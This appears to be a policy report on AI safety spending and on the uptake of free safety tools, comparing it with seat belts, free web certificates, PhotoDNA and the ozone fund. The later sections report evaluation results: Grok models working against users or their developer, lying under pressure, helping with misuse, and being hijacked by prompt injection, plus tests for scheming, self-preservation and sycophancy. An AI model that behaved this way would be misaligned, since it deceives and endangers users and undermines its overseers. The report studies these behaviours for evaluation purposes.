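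The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports their account. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it got worse after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start.

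OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. One source told Kahn that the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the final year. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI still has time to meet the commitment.

The words "secured to date" matter even more because OpenAI's computing power has grown so quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 was about the same as what OpenAI had at the end of that year, and that it reserved a fifth of this, about 21,000 chips, for safety throughout the four years.

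| End of year | OpenAI's fleet, in H100 equivalents | 21,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

If the promise meant 5 percent a year, the share at the end of 2025 would have been only 0.3 percent. OpenAI may have meant to count chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promised amount larger. Even then, an amount fixed in 2023 shrinks quickly as a share of the company's computing power.

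After the team closed, OpenAI described the pledge more broadly. In a mid-2024 letter, US senators asked OpenAI what percentage of its compute went to safety research if it was not honouring the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was still honouring the pledge, and that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same claim on X. According to NDTV, he wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources", without limiting this to compute secured by July 2023.

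The original announcement partly supports this version, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. Under the broader wording, that product work could count towards the 20 percent, so OpenAI could meet the target without giving any more compute to aligning superintelligence.

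Altman's shorter wording could also mislead readers about how much compute is involved. A fifth of a $50 billion annual compute budget is $10 billion, while renting 21,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $360 million.

According to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026 found that the Superalignment team received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, far below the pledge, and on the company's oldest hardware. Growth in the fleet can't explain so low a figure. When the team closed in May 2024, a fifth of the 2023 fleet would still have been well above 5 percent of the total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left by August.

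OpenAI still spent on safety, and Olson later counted about 200 safety staff there. But its public promise of a specific figure did not protect the budget for long-term research. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it more compute. When a safety team's budget depends on one executive's standing, other developers could easily lose it as a source of free safety methods.

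### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had an obvious opportunity to publish a safety budget in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company must give US regulators before offering shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the filing in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). His ten main findings include $141 billion raised, $131 billion still on hand and roughly $800 billion committed to future compute, but none is an amount spent on safety. He also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

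The filing does describe Anthropic's legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives its directors some legal room to spend money on safety that shareholders might prefer to keep, but it does not require them to spend any particular sum. One percent of the compute commitments would be $8 billion, and an investor could not tell from the duty alone whether safety would get more or less than that.

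### Why fixed costs weigh most on small developers

Whatever the true totals are, the same safety measures can be a trivial expense for one developer and a serious one for another. Some costs grow with the size of the business. A guard model that checks every answer costs more as customers ask more questions. Other costs are roughly fixed, such as designing a test for dangerous abilities or employing a team that knows how to run it. If $F$ is the fixed cost, $v$ is the overhead that grows with the budget, and $B$ is the budget, then safety's share of the budget is

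$$s = \frac{F}{B} + v$$

As the budget grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A safety measure that added 1 percent to all of that spending would cost $500 million. If it applied only to answering customers' questions, and that took half of the compute, as it did in 2025, it would cost $250 million. A safety team costing $20 million a year would add 0.04 percent to the budget. For a developer with a budget of $200 million, the 1 percent measure would cost $2 million, but the same team would take 10 percent of the budget.

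A $200 million budget is realistic for a small developer, as the figures for Z.ai and MiniMax show.

| Budget | 1 percent overhead | $20 million team as a share |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's research compute, $141 million | $1.4 million | 14.2% |
| Example developer, $200 million | $2 million | 10% |
| Z.ai's research compute, $216 million | $2.2 million | 9.3% |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2024, $5 billion | $50 million | 0.4% |
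| OpenAI's compute in 2026, $50 billion | $500 million | 0.04% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai cover only research compute. Both companies also pay for staff and for running their products, so the team's cost would be a smaller share of their total spending. As a share of research compute spending alone, the team's cost would still be more than twenty times as large for Z.ai as for OpenAI in 2024.

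In practice, a small developer would hire a smaller team. If the $200 million developer spent the same 0.04 percent as OpenAI, though, it would have $80,000 a year, which might not pay for one specialist. Some work is easier at a small company, since it has fewer models to test and fewer customers to protect. But designing a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes about as much expertise for a model with a million users as for one with a billion.

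Free shared tools therefore help small developers most. Suppose ready-made tests and guard models cut the cost of the team from $20 million to $5 million, which covers installation and maintenance. Both developers save $15 million. The team's cost falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent of the small developer's budget, but only from 0.04 to 0.01 percent of OpenAI's. Large developers gain more from research that cuts running costs. Halving a 1 percent overhead would save OpenAI $250 million and the small developer $1 million. In this example, before any savings, the team and the overhead cost the same for a developer with a budget of $2 billion.

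The difference matters more if small developers can build capable models cheaply. Denain and Wu point out that when most research compute goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leaders could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. One way to learn from the leaders is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A developer that catches up this way could have a dangerous model long before it had a large budget, and the fixed cost of safety would then be very large compared with the cost of building the model.

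The evidence that companies catch up by skipping most of the exploration is mixed. A company that does this should use a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Small developers are not necessarily careless about safety, and some of the less careful developers may be very large. A company with billions to spend can easily afford a $20 million safety team, so if it doesn't have one, cost isn't the reason, and free tools would do little to change its decision.

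## What happened when other industries gave safety technology away

Other industries have given safety technology away, and their experience gives some idea of how much this helps it spread. Volvo let rival car makers use its seat belt. A nonprofit gave websites the certificates they need for encryption, and Microsoft shared a tool that finds known images of child sexual abuse. Rich countries went further and paid poorer ones to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All four technologies spread widely, but laws, warnings or public pressure often encouraged adoption too, so it is hard to tell how much the free release contributed.

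### Volvo's three-point seat belt

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a seat belt that crossed both the chest and the hips and could be fastened with one hand. Volvo made it standard in the front seats of its cars on Nordic markets in 1959 and elsewhere in 1963. Volvo says it immediately made the patent available to all car makers, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates that decision to about 1963. Other makers still had to pay for the belts and their anchor points, and many customers were sceptical.

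Swedish drivers adopted seat belts quickly, but most of the belts were not Volvo's design. *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin, 1981) cites an official estimate that by 1962 more than 60 percent of cars in Sweden had some kind of belt in the front seats. The most common type was a single diagonal strap, which gave poor protection if a door flew open. Until the mid-1960s, almost all three-point belts were in Volvos. Several other manufacturers then chose a rival three-point design with the buckle on a loose strap, because it was simpler to install and market, although it could injure the abdomen. For some years, worse but more convenient designs were therefore more widely used than Volvo's, even though Volvo's was free or soon would be.

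How quickly rivals adopted Volvo's design depends on when Volvo opened the patent. Klippan, a large Swedish belt maker, switched to Volvo's approach in 1964. If Volvo opened the patent in 1959, the free design had little effect on its rivals for five years, but if it did so in 1963, Klippan followed within about a year. In either case, regulation completed the switch. Swedish rules of July 1966 banned the diagonal belt from seats next to a door and in practice removed the loose-buckle design. Sweden made three-point belts compulsory in front seats about ten years after Volvo had made them standard.

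By 1964, most manufacturers in the US were fitting front lap belts, according to RoSPA's *Seat Belts*. The law did not require belts in new cars until four years later, so manufacturers adopted lap belts voluntarily, but these were again simpler than Volvo's belt.

Seat belts only protect people who wear them. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977) reports that 25 to 30 percent of people in the front seats of Swedish Volvos wore belts in 1965–66, and about 40 percent in 1971–72. Use rose to about 70 percent in newer models after Volvo added a reel that wound the belt away and a light that reminded people to fasten it. These figures come from accidents that Volvo investigated, so they may not match ordinary driving. American drivers were much slower to start wearing belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* reports that only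 about 11 percent wore them in 1979, eleven years after belts became compulsory equipment.

Laws and fines had a much larger effect than availability. The table combines figures from Bohlin and the Transportation Research Board, New York surveys reported by the CDC (the US public health agency), and German figures from *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by Germany's patent office (DPMA).

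| Where | Wearing before | What changed | Wearing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | just over 20% | State laws, early 1970s | about 75% |
| Volvos in Sweden | about 50% | National law, 1975 | over 90% |
| New York | 16% | State law | 57% after three months, 46% after nine |
| United States | 14% in 1984 | Laws in many states | 42% in 1987 |
| West Germany | about 60% | A fine, added in 1984 to a law of 1976 | over 90% |

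Volvo's *The 3-point safety belt has saved more than a million lives* also attributes belt use mainly to legislation, fines, campaigns and inspections, even though Volvo has an incentive to credit its own invention.

Seat belt use fits poorly with the rule that people adopt a measure when its benefit to them outweighs the burden. *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports that belts reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 percent. Belts were already in cars and took a few seconds to fasten, but for decades most Americans didn't wear them. They may have found belts uncomfortable or not expected to crash. Managers who have never seen an AI catastrophe could make a similar mistake, though a company should weigh risks better than a driver does.

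American regulators also tried to increase belt use through engineering, by requiring cars of the 1974 model year to have an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the driver fastened the belt. One survey in Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found 59 percent of drivers belted in these cars, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and light. Drivers hated the interlock, many disconnected it, and Congress soon barred regulators from requiring it. The replacement was a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tested an eight-second version in rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8 percent in cars with no reminder.

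Car makers eventually campaigned for laws requiring people to wear seat belts, to avoid a more expensive rule. In 1984 the US government decided to require automatic protection, such as air bags, but said it might drop the requirement if state belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. The industry set up an organisation called Traffic Safety Now to lobby for those laws. The states missed the target, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of the population.

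In 2025, 91.3 percent of Americans in front seats wore seat belts. The rate was 91.9 percent in states where police can stop a driver solely for a seat belt violation and 88.7 percent in the rest, a gap of 3.2 points. In 2002 the gap was 11 points. States have changed groups since then, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but the narrowing is what one would expect if a legal duty had gradually become a habit.

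Volvo's openness probably helped most by making it easier for regulators to require seat belts. Bohlin believed that Volvo's 1967 study of more than 28,000 accidents was decisive in debates over the American belt standard and Australia's wearing laws. Regulators had evidence that the belt worked, and the free patent let them require it without handing one company a monopoly. They might have required it even if Volvo had charged for the patent, since a modest royalty would hardly have stopped a government that wanted belts in cars.

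### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. To use it, the site needs a certificate, a digital document issued by a certificate authority to confirm that the encryption key belongs to that site. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues) reports that in 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and had to repeat the work every year or so. About 20 percent of certificates expired without being renewed.

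Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. It gave away both certificates and software that obtains, installs and renews them automatically. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. Its 2018 budget was about $3 million. It could not remove one obstacle created by other companies. An encrypted page cannot embed unencrypted content, so sites whose advertising networks served unencrypted ads had to change networks first, as The Intercept (2014) noted.

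The share of web traffic that used encryption rose quickly over the same period.

| Date | Page loads over HTTPS | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Chrome |
| August 2016 | 45.5% | Firefox |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Chrome |

The middle figure comes from a talk by Josh Aas, the nonprofit's director, which Linux.com reported in *Let's Encrypt: Every Server on the Internet Should Have a Certificate*. The other figures come from Aas and colleagues, who founded or worked with the project and credit it with significant growth in encryption.

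They are right about websites, but their data make it hard to give Let's Encrypt direct credit for most of the traffic. In September 2019, its certificates secured only 3.7 percent of the encrypted connections opened by users of Firefox's test version. Connections and page loads are different units, but even if all those sites had been unencrypted before, they could explain only a few percentage points of the rise of 40 or more points in encrypted page loads. Most traffic goes to a small number of popular sites, and those mostly bought certificates from someone else. Only 5 percent of the encrypted sites in the top thousand used Let's Encrypt, compared with 35 percent in the top million.

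Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell from 62,000 to 20,000. In 2019, 30,000 were using Let's Encrypt, so at least 12,000 of the newly encrypted sites had gone to another authority. The number is probably much higher, because many of the popular sites that use Let's Encrypt had already encrypted their traffic and switched from another authority.

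Large sites could already afford a $178 certificate, and they had other reasons to encrypt. They worried about government surveillance and about internet providers inserting advertisements into their pages. In 2014, before Let's Encrypt had issued any certificates, *The New York Times* challenged other news sites to switch to HTTPS by the end of 2015.

Browser warnings are the clearest example of a free release making a later penalty possible. Browsers used to show a reassuring symbol on encrypted sites. Aas and colleagues explain that once encryption was widespread, Chrome, Firefox and others could start marking unencrypted sites as insecure instead, which pushed more sites to switch. A browser that did this in 2015 would have put a warning on more than half of all page loads, and people would soon have learned to ignore it. It would also have been harsh on a hobbyist who had to pay $178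 to remove the warning.

Two earlier schemes help separate the effect of price from that of other obstacles. From 2011, StartCom offered free certificates for non-commercial use, but it didn't fully automate the process and charged for cancelling certificates. Most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. DANE, a technical standard published in 2012, also promised free authentication. Websites couldn't benefit from it until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it until websites used it, so almost nobody adopted it. Let's Encrypt arranged for an established authority to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the first day. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of Let's Encrypt's first year, also treats technical complexity and poor economic incentives as separate obstacles.

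Hosting companies accounted for much of the remaining adoption. Around 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some turned on encryption for every customer. One, Unified Layer, hosted 27 percent of publicly reachable domain names with Let's Encrypt certificates. Through these companies, millions of small website owners started using encryption without having to make any decision.

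### Microsoft's PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA turns a picture into a hash, a string of numbers that identifies the picture but can't be used to reconstruct it. A platform compares the hash of each upload with those of known child abuse images. This is useful because the same images often circulate for years, as Microsoft explained. Microsoft donated the technology to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of such images, and offers it free to qualified organisations (*Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits*).

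Facebook became the first online service outside Microsoft to adopt PhotoDNA, in May 2011 (Price, 2011, *Facebook Begins Using Microsoft's PhotoDNA Technology*). By the time Microsoft introduced a cloud version, more than 70 companies and organisations were using PhotoDNA. They included some of the largest platforms but were few compared with all the services that accept pictures from users. Microsoft acknowledged that one reason was the time, money and technical expertise needed to set up the original version and keep it current. The cloud version removed much of that work for smaller companies. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, now handles licences and usually answers requests within a week.

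Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* notes that some companies still use no such tools, although Google and Meta offer their own. Apple built its own matching system, NeuralHash, then abandoned its plans to use it when critics objected. It had already paid to develop the tool and had the engineers to run it, so a lower price would have made no difference. The private benefit of adoption may well have been negative, because Apple would have taken the criticism while most of the benefit went to children.

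Facebook, by contrast, announced its adoption publicly and received favourable press, and a service full of family photographs has an obvious commercial interest in keeping abuse off it. For companies in that position, a free tool removes a real obstacle. A company that holds out because of privacy, or its reputation for privacy, needs a different tool or a legal duty. Adoption can also be fairly shallow, since matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, and platforms need further systems to catch new ones.

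### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its Multilateral Fund, established in 1991, went further than giving technology away. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the Fund covers developing countries' "incremental costs" through grants or cheap loans. If a refrigerator factory would spend $2 million on new equipment for the old chemical or $3 million on equipment for a safer one, the incremental cost is $1 million, and a full grant would cover it.

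The sums were modest for a global programme. Spending had reached about $900 million when developing countries' first limits took effect, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, and later passed $3 billion, according to UNEP. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, an environmental advocacy group, gives an average of about $500 million for each three-year period. Split evenly among the 147 countries now eligible, that is about $1.1 million a year each.

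Adoption eventually became almost universal, with 197 nations in the treaty. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that developing countries are now ahead of schedule in reducing HCFCs, a later group of ozone-depleting chemicals. However, the agency is concerned that production of HCFCs has exceeded their consumption every year since 2014, and that the Fund has left much of its current budget unspent. This suggests that money alone does not make governments or factories act as fast as they can.

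IGSD, which was arguing for a bigger budget for the Fund at the time, credits it with a large part of the treaty's success. But the Fund never operated alone. Every member accepted binding limits, although developing countries had extra time to meet them. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. A United Nations handbook on the treaty lists possible measures against members that broke the rules. Because these pressures accompanied the payments, nobody can observe what the payments would have achieved without them. The Fund's official purpose was to enable countries to comply with the limits, which suggests that its designers never expected payment to replace them.

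Anyone who promises to cover the cost of safety should expect to pay more than once. Some factories replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to UNEP, when governments decided to reduce HFCs too, they agreed that the Fund could pay those factories to convert again. The loss of performance from alignment similarly reappeared when developers began training reasoning models.

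### What separates fast adoption from slow

Giving the technology away was not enough to get it adopted in any of these cases. How quickly it was adopted had more to do with what adopters gained, how much work adoption still took, who made the choice, and what happened to those who refused.

| Technology | Private benefit | Remaining work | Default | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt | Large, but invisible until a crash | A few seconds on every trip | Usually off | A fine, once laws came |
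| Let's Encrypt | Protects visitors and avoids warnings | Almost none after setup | On at many hosting companies | A browser warning |
| PhotoDNA | Mostly reputation | Setup and upkeep, less with the cloud version | Off | Mainly bad publicity |
| Ozone-safe chemicals | Small, apart from access to the Fund and trade | Converting factories, largely at the Fund's expense | None | Treaty measures and trade restrictions |

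A safety measure spreads faster when its adopters can see that it benefits them. Training AI models on human feedback had this advantage. Protection against a rare catastrophe is more like a seat belt, because the developer accepts a small burden every day and, if all goes well, never sees a benefit.

Let's Encrypt could use automation to serve millions of sites because every certificate does the same job in the same way. That kind of automation is harder to achieve for AI safety measures. Adding ready-made safety documents to a model's training data comes fairly close, since a developer can use the files as they are. A probe that screens for jailbreaks is harder to automate because each new model needs its own. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is harder still, because someone has to understand the results and decide what to do about them.

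Defaults could help a lot with companies that build on other people's models. A cloud company that runs open-weight models for thousands of customers could turn on a guard model for all of them, much as hosting companies turned on encryption. But people will work around a default that gets in their way, as they did with the interlock. A bigger limitation is that no host sets the defaults for a laggard training its own frontier model, which is the kind of developer that matters most in the weakest-link argument.

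Penalties did the most to increase seat belt use, partly because a police officer can see whether a driver is wearing one. A browser can likewise check a website's certificate in a fraction of a second. But most AI safety work is invisible from outside. A customer can notice that a model refuses a harmful request, but can't tell whether the developer tested it carefully before release or ignored the result. A government or large customer that wanted to punish developers for skipping such work would first need disclosure or inspection to find out who had skipped it.

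## Who uses free AI safety tools and shared evaluations

AI developers can get a good deal of safety software for free, including testing frameworks, tools that search for bad behaviour, and guard models. At least one developer with a poor safety record runs some of this software on its best models and publishes the results. There is much less evidence that the results change what such developers release.

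### Five levels of use

The word "use" covers very different amounts of commitment, which fall roughly into five levels.

| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Someone has released the tool, and the developer could get it | A public release |
| Downloaded | The developer has a copy | A download that someone can trace to the developer |
| Run on a real model | The developer has used the tool on a model it sells or plans to sell | Test logs, or a statement naming the model |
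| Reported publicly | The developer has published the results | A safety report with scores |
| Allowed to affect a release | A result led the developer to retrain, restrict, delay or cancel a model | A record of the result and of the decision that followed |

In the argument for lowering the alignment tax, only regular use at the last level counts as adoption. A company can skip a level, for example by delaying a model because of a bad test result without telling anyone. So a developer that publishes nothing may be doing more than it appears to, though outsiders have no particular reason to assume so.

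Download counts are a poor guide to who uses free AI safety tools. If a company runs a guard model on 200 servers, and each server downloads a new copy when it restarts every night, that produces 6,000 downloads in a 30-day month. Another company might download the same model once, copy it internally and use it to screen every answer it sends to customers. The count would also include students and researchers who tried the model for an afternoon.

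Membership lists show even less. A company can join a safety alliance because one manager approved the use of its logo, without downloading anything.

### Inspect and Petri

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its testing framework, Inspect, in May 2024. According to its documentation, a test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of problems, a solver, which is the series of steps the model goes through, and a scorer, which marks the answer. In a test of hacking ability, the dataset might be a set of deliberately insecure computers, the solver might let the model run commands on them, and the scorer might check whether the model found a hidden password. To test a different model, the developer changes the model's name and keeps the rest.

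UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 200 ready-made evaluations and more than 240 contributors to Inspect's code. It also names Apollo Research and METR as enthusiastic users. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its own testing platform on Inspect.

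Apollo's remark is good evidence that free software saves a testing team a lot of work. But Apollo and METR exist to test models, and would surely have kept testing them without Inspect. For less careful developers, the important question is whether free software leads them to run tests they would otherwise have skipped. The institute's director writes in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its related tools, but doesn't name any of the companies.

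Petri, which Anthropic released free in October 2025, automates a different job: writing and scoring the conversations used to test a model. A Petri audit starts from a short description of a situation, such as an employee discovering that their company is hiding a fraud, rather than the fixed list of questions that many tests use. One AI model, the auditor, plays the people and computer systems that the tested model deals with, and tries various ways to make it misbehave. Another model then reads the conversation and scores it. People still have to decide what to look for and check that the scores are sensible.

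### What xAI did with the free tools

Elon Musk's company xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, is a well-documented user that is not among the most careful companies. Its models are close to the frontier, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and Mistral. It therefore closely resembles the capable but careless developer in the weakest-link argument.

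Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised xAI in July 2025 for launching Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers normally publish. By August 20, the date of its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI had used Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and Grok 4 had solved 43 percent of them. It had also used Anthropic's test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and OpenAI's test of whether a model can manipulate another model into saying a secret word.

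So a careless developer ran shared tools on a frontier model and published the scores. The timing weakens the example, though, because xAI published the scores more than a month after the model went on sale. It gave no dates for the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it tested the model before launch.

By April 2026 the company had built an internal auditing tool on top of the second version of Petri. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which three of its models misbehaved.

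| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with misuse in a chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helps with misuse when its standing instructions encourage it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Works against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Works against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |

xAI deserves credit for publishing the second row, which shows the newest model doing worst. The company said this was because the model had become better at following instructions, and it reported no change to the model or its release in response.

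Grok 4.20 also appears to have done worse than Grok 4 on two other public tests. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out crimes such as fraud, Grok 4 complied with 14 percent of requests and Grok 4.20 with 30 percent. On AgentDojo, which tests whether text hidden in a tool's output can hijack the model, the success rate of attacks rose from 2 to 33 percent. Some of the rise may come from differences in how the company set up the tests, since it had given Grok 4 extra protective instructions. The company still released Grok 4.20 and said it would keep exploring further protections.

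xAI came closest to acting on a test result in biology. Grok 4.20 scored 54 percent on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, compared with 22 percent for human experts. xAI reports this and other results on public biology and chemistry tests, and says it introduced filters for requests about restricted knowledge "in response to these results". If that is right, shared tests affected a release. But Grok 4 already had biological and chemical filters in August 2025, so it is unclear how much of the filtering was new. A filter is also one of the least disruptive responses available, because the developer can still start selling the model on schedule.

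In another case, a bad result did not stop xAI from releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's own safety rules set a limit of 50 percent on the dishonesty rate in MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model's rate was 71.9 percent. A comment under the post argues that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with the risk of misalignment. If the comment is right, the limit was badly chosen, but xAI chose it and then did not keep to it.

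SpaceXAI was still testing its models a year after the Grok 4 report. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) includes the virology test and a revised version of MASK. The card's contents list has no heading for an audit like the one based on Petri, though the company could have run one without giving it a heading.

### Guard models, ROOST and Chinese developers

Much less is public about who uses open guard models. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, labels a user's request or a model's answer as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, is more flexible because it reasons about whether content breaks a policy that the developer writes in ordinary language. A games company and a medical website can therefore use the same model with different rules, and change those rules without retraining it. The reasoning takes extra compute, which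 matters to a company that wants to screen every message.

Because both models have open weights, a company can run them on its own machines without telling Meta or OpenAI. This is part of their appeal, but it also makes it hard for Meta and OpenAI to find out who uses them. A company that says it runs a guard model may only log the warnings without blocking or changing anything, in which case the guard doesn't affect what reaches the public.

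ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that launched in 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI and Discord. It gives smaller online platforms free software for finding and reviewing harmful content, much as the cloud version of PhotoDNA did for known abuse images. The software is best suited to companies that host other people's posts and don't train frontier models. Wide use of ROOST would make those platforms safer, but it would provide very little evidence about whether careless AI developers test their models.

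Published scores are the easiest evidence to find on Chinese developers, but they don't show whether the developers run evaluations themselves. Many of these developers publish their model weights, so a government or university abroad can run Inspect on a Chinese model without the developer's involvement.

DeepSeek itself ran some shared tests on its R1 model, and its 2025 paper in *Nature* includes R1's scores on public safety tests such as HarmBench, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. But R1 had been public since January and the paper appeared in September, too late to inform anyone's decision about the original release. Alibaba released its own free guard model, Qwen3Guard. Chinese developers evidently do some safety work, and they may prefer their own tools to American or British ones.

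### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also share evaluations by testing each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. A rival's tests can catch problems that the developer didn't think to look for, and the rival has no commercial reason to play them down.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing, among other things. Anthropic judged that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

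OpenAI tested Claude models for vulnerability to jailbreaks, scheming, false statements and failure to prioritize the right instructions when instructions conflicted. The models generally handled conflicting instructions well. On questions designed to produce false statements, they often declined to answer when unsure, which avoids errors but might be a drawback for a customer who wanted an answer.

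OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their original release, though they could have influenced later versions. Anthropic's tests also left out GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. To serve as a check on releases, cross-testing would have to take place before the launch of each new model. Engadget mentions no plan to repeat the exercise.

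Cross-testing is also harder to spread than a free tool, because it needs a rival's cooperation. Earlier in the same month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. If two of the companies most interested in safety have this much trouble sharing access, a less careful developer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer for cross-testing.

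### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance has many members, but membership alone does not show that free safety tools are succeeding. The chip maker NVIDIA launched the alliance on July 27, 2026, to develop open tools for securing software and AI agents. By August 11 it had more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists Mistral and SpaceXAI among the inaugural partners.

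Those are two of the three companies with failing grades in the 2026 safety index. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Membership therefore does not seem to be a good sign of careful practice. More likely, the alliance attracts companies with an interest in open models. NVIDIA used the launch to argue against blanket restrictions on such models, and a company might join mainly to support that position.

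Joining the Open Secure AI Alliance appears to commit a company to very little. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance invites members to contribute tools or research, collaborate on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. The site lists no requirement to test a model, publish a result or hold back a release.

Members have contributed real software, however. NVIDIA highlighted these contributions.

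| Contributor | Contribution | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NOOA | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit |
| HPE | Work on SPIFFE/SPIRE | Verifies the identity of agents and services |
| Hugging Face | Safetensors | Stores model weights in a format that can't run hidden code |
| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software |
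| Microsoft | MDASH | Coordinates several agents to find and prove software bugs |
| SpaceXAI | Grok Build | Publishes the code of a coding agent |

SPIFFE and Safetensors are years older than the alliance, so it didn't create them. Most items on the list protect the user's own systems from attackers or faulty software, which gives companies a strong private reason to adopt them. Outsiders can now inspect the code of one product, Grok Build, which is useful but doesn't make Grok itself safer. NVIDIA mentions no contribution from Mistral and no change in how Mistral or SpaceXAI tests models before release.

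The alliance's most demanding proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting accidents involving AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Under the draft that Axios describes, a member would have to report an AI system that broke into someone else's computers, even if the system had mistaken them for a simulation. The member would send a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also have to keep records of the agent's actions and permissions.

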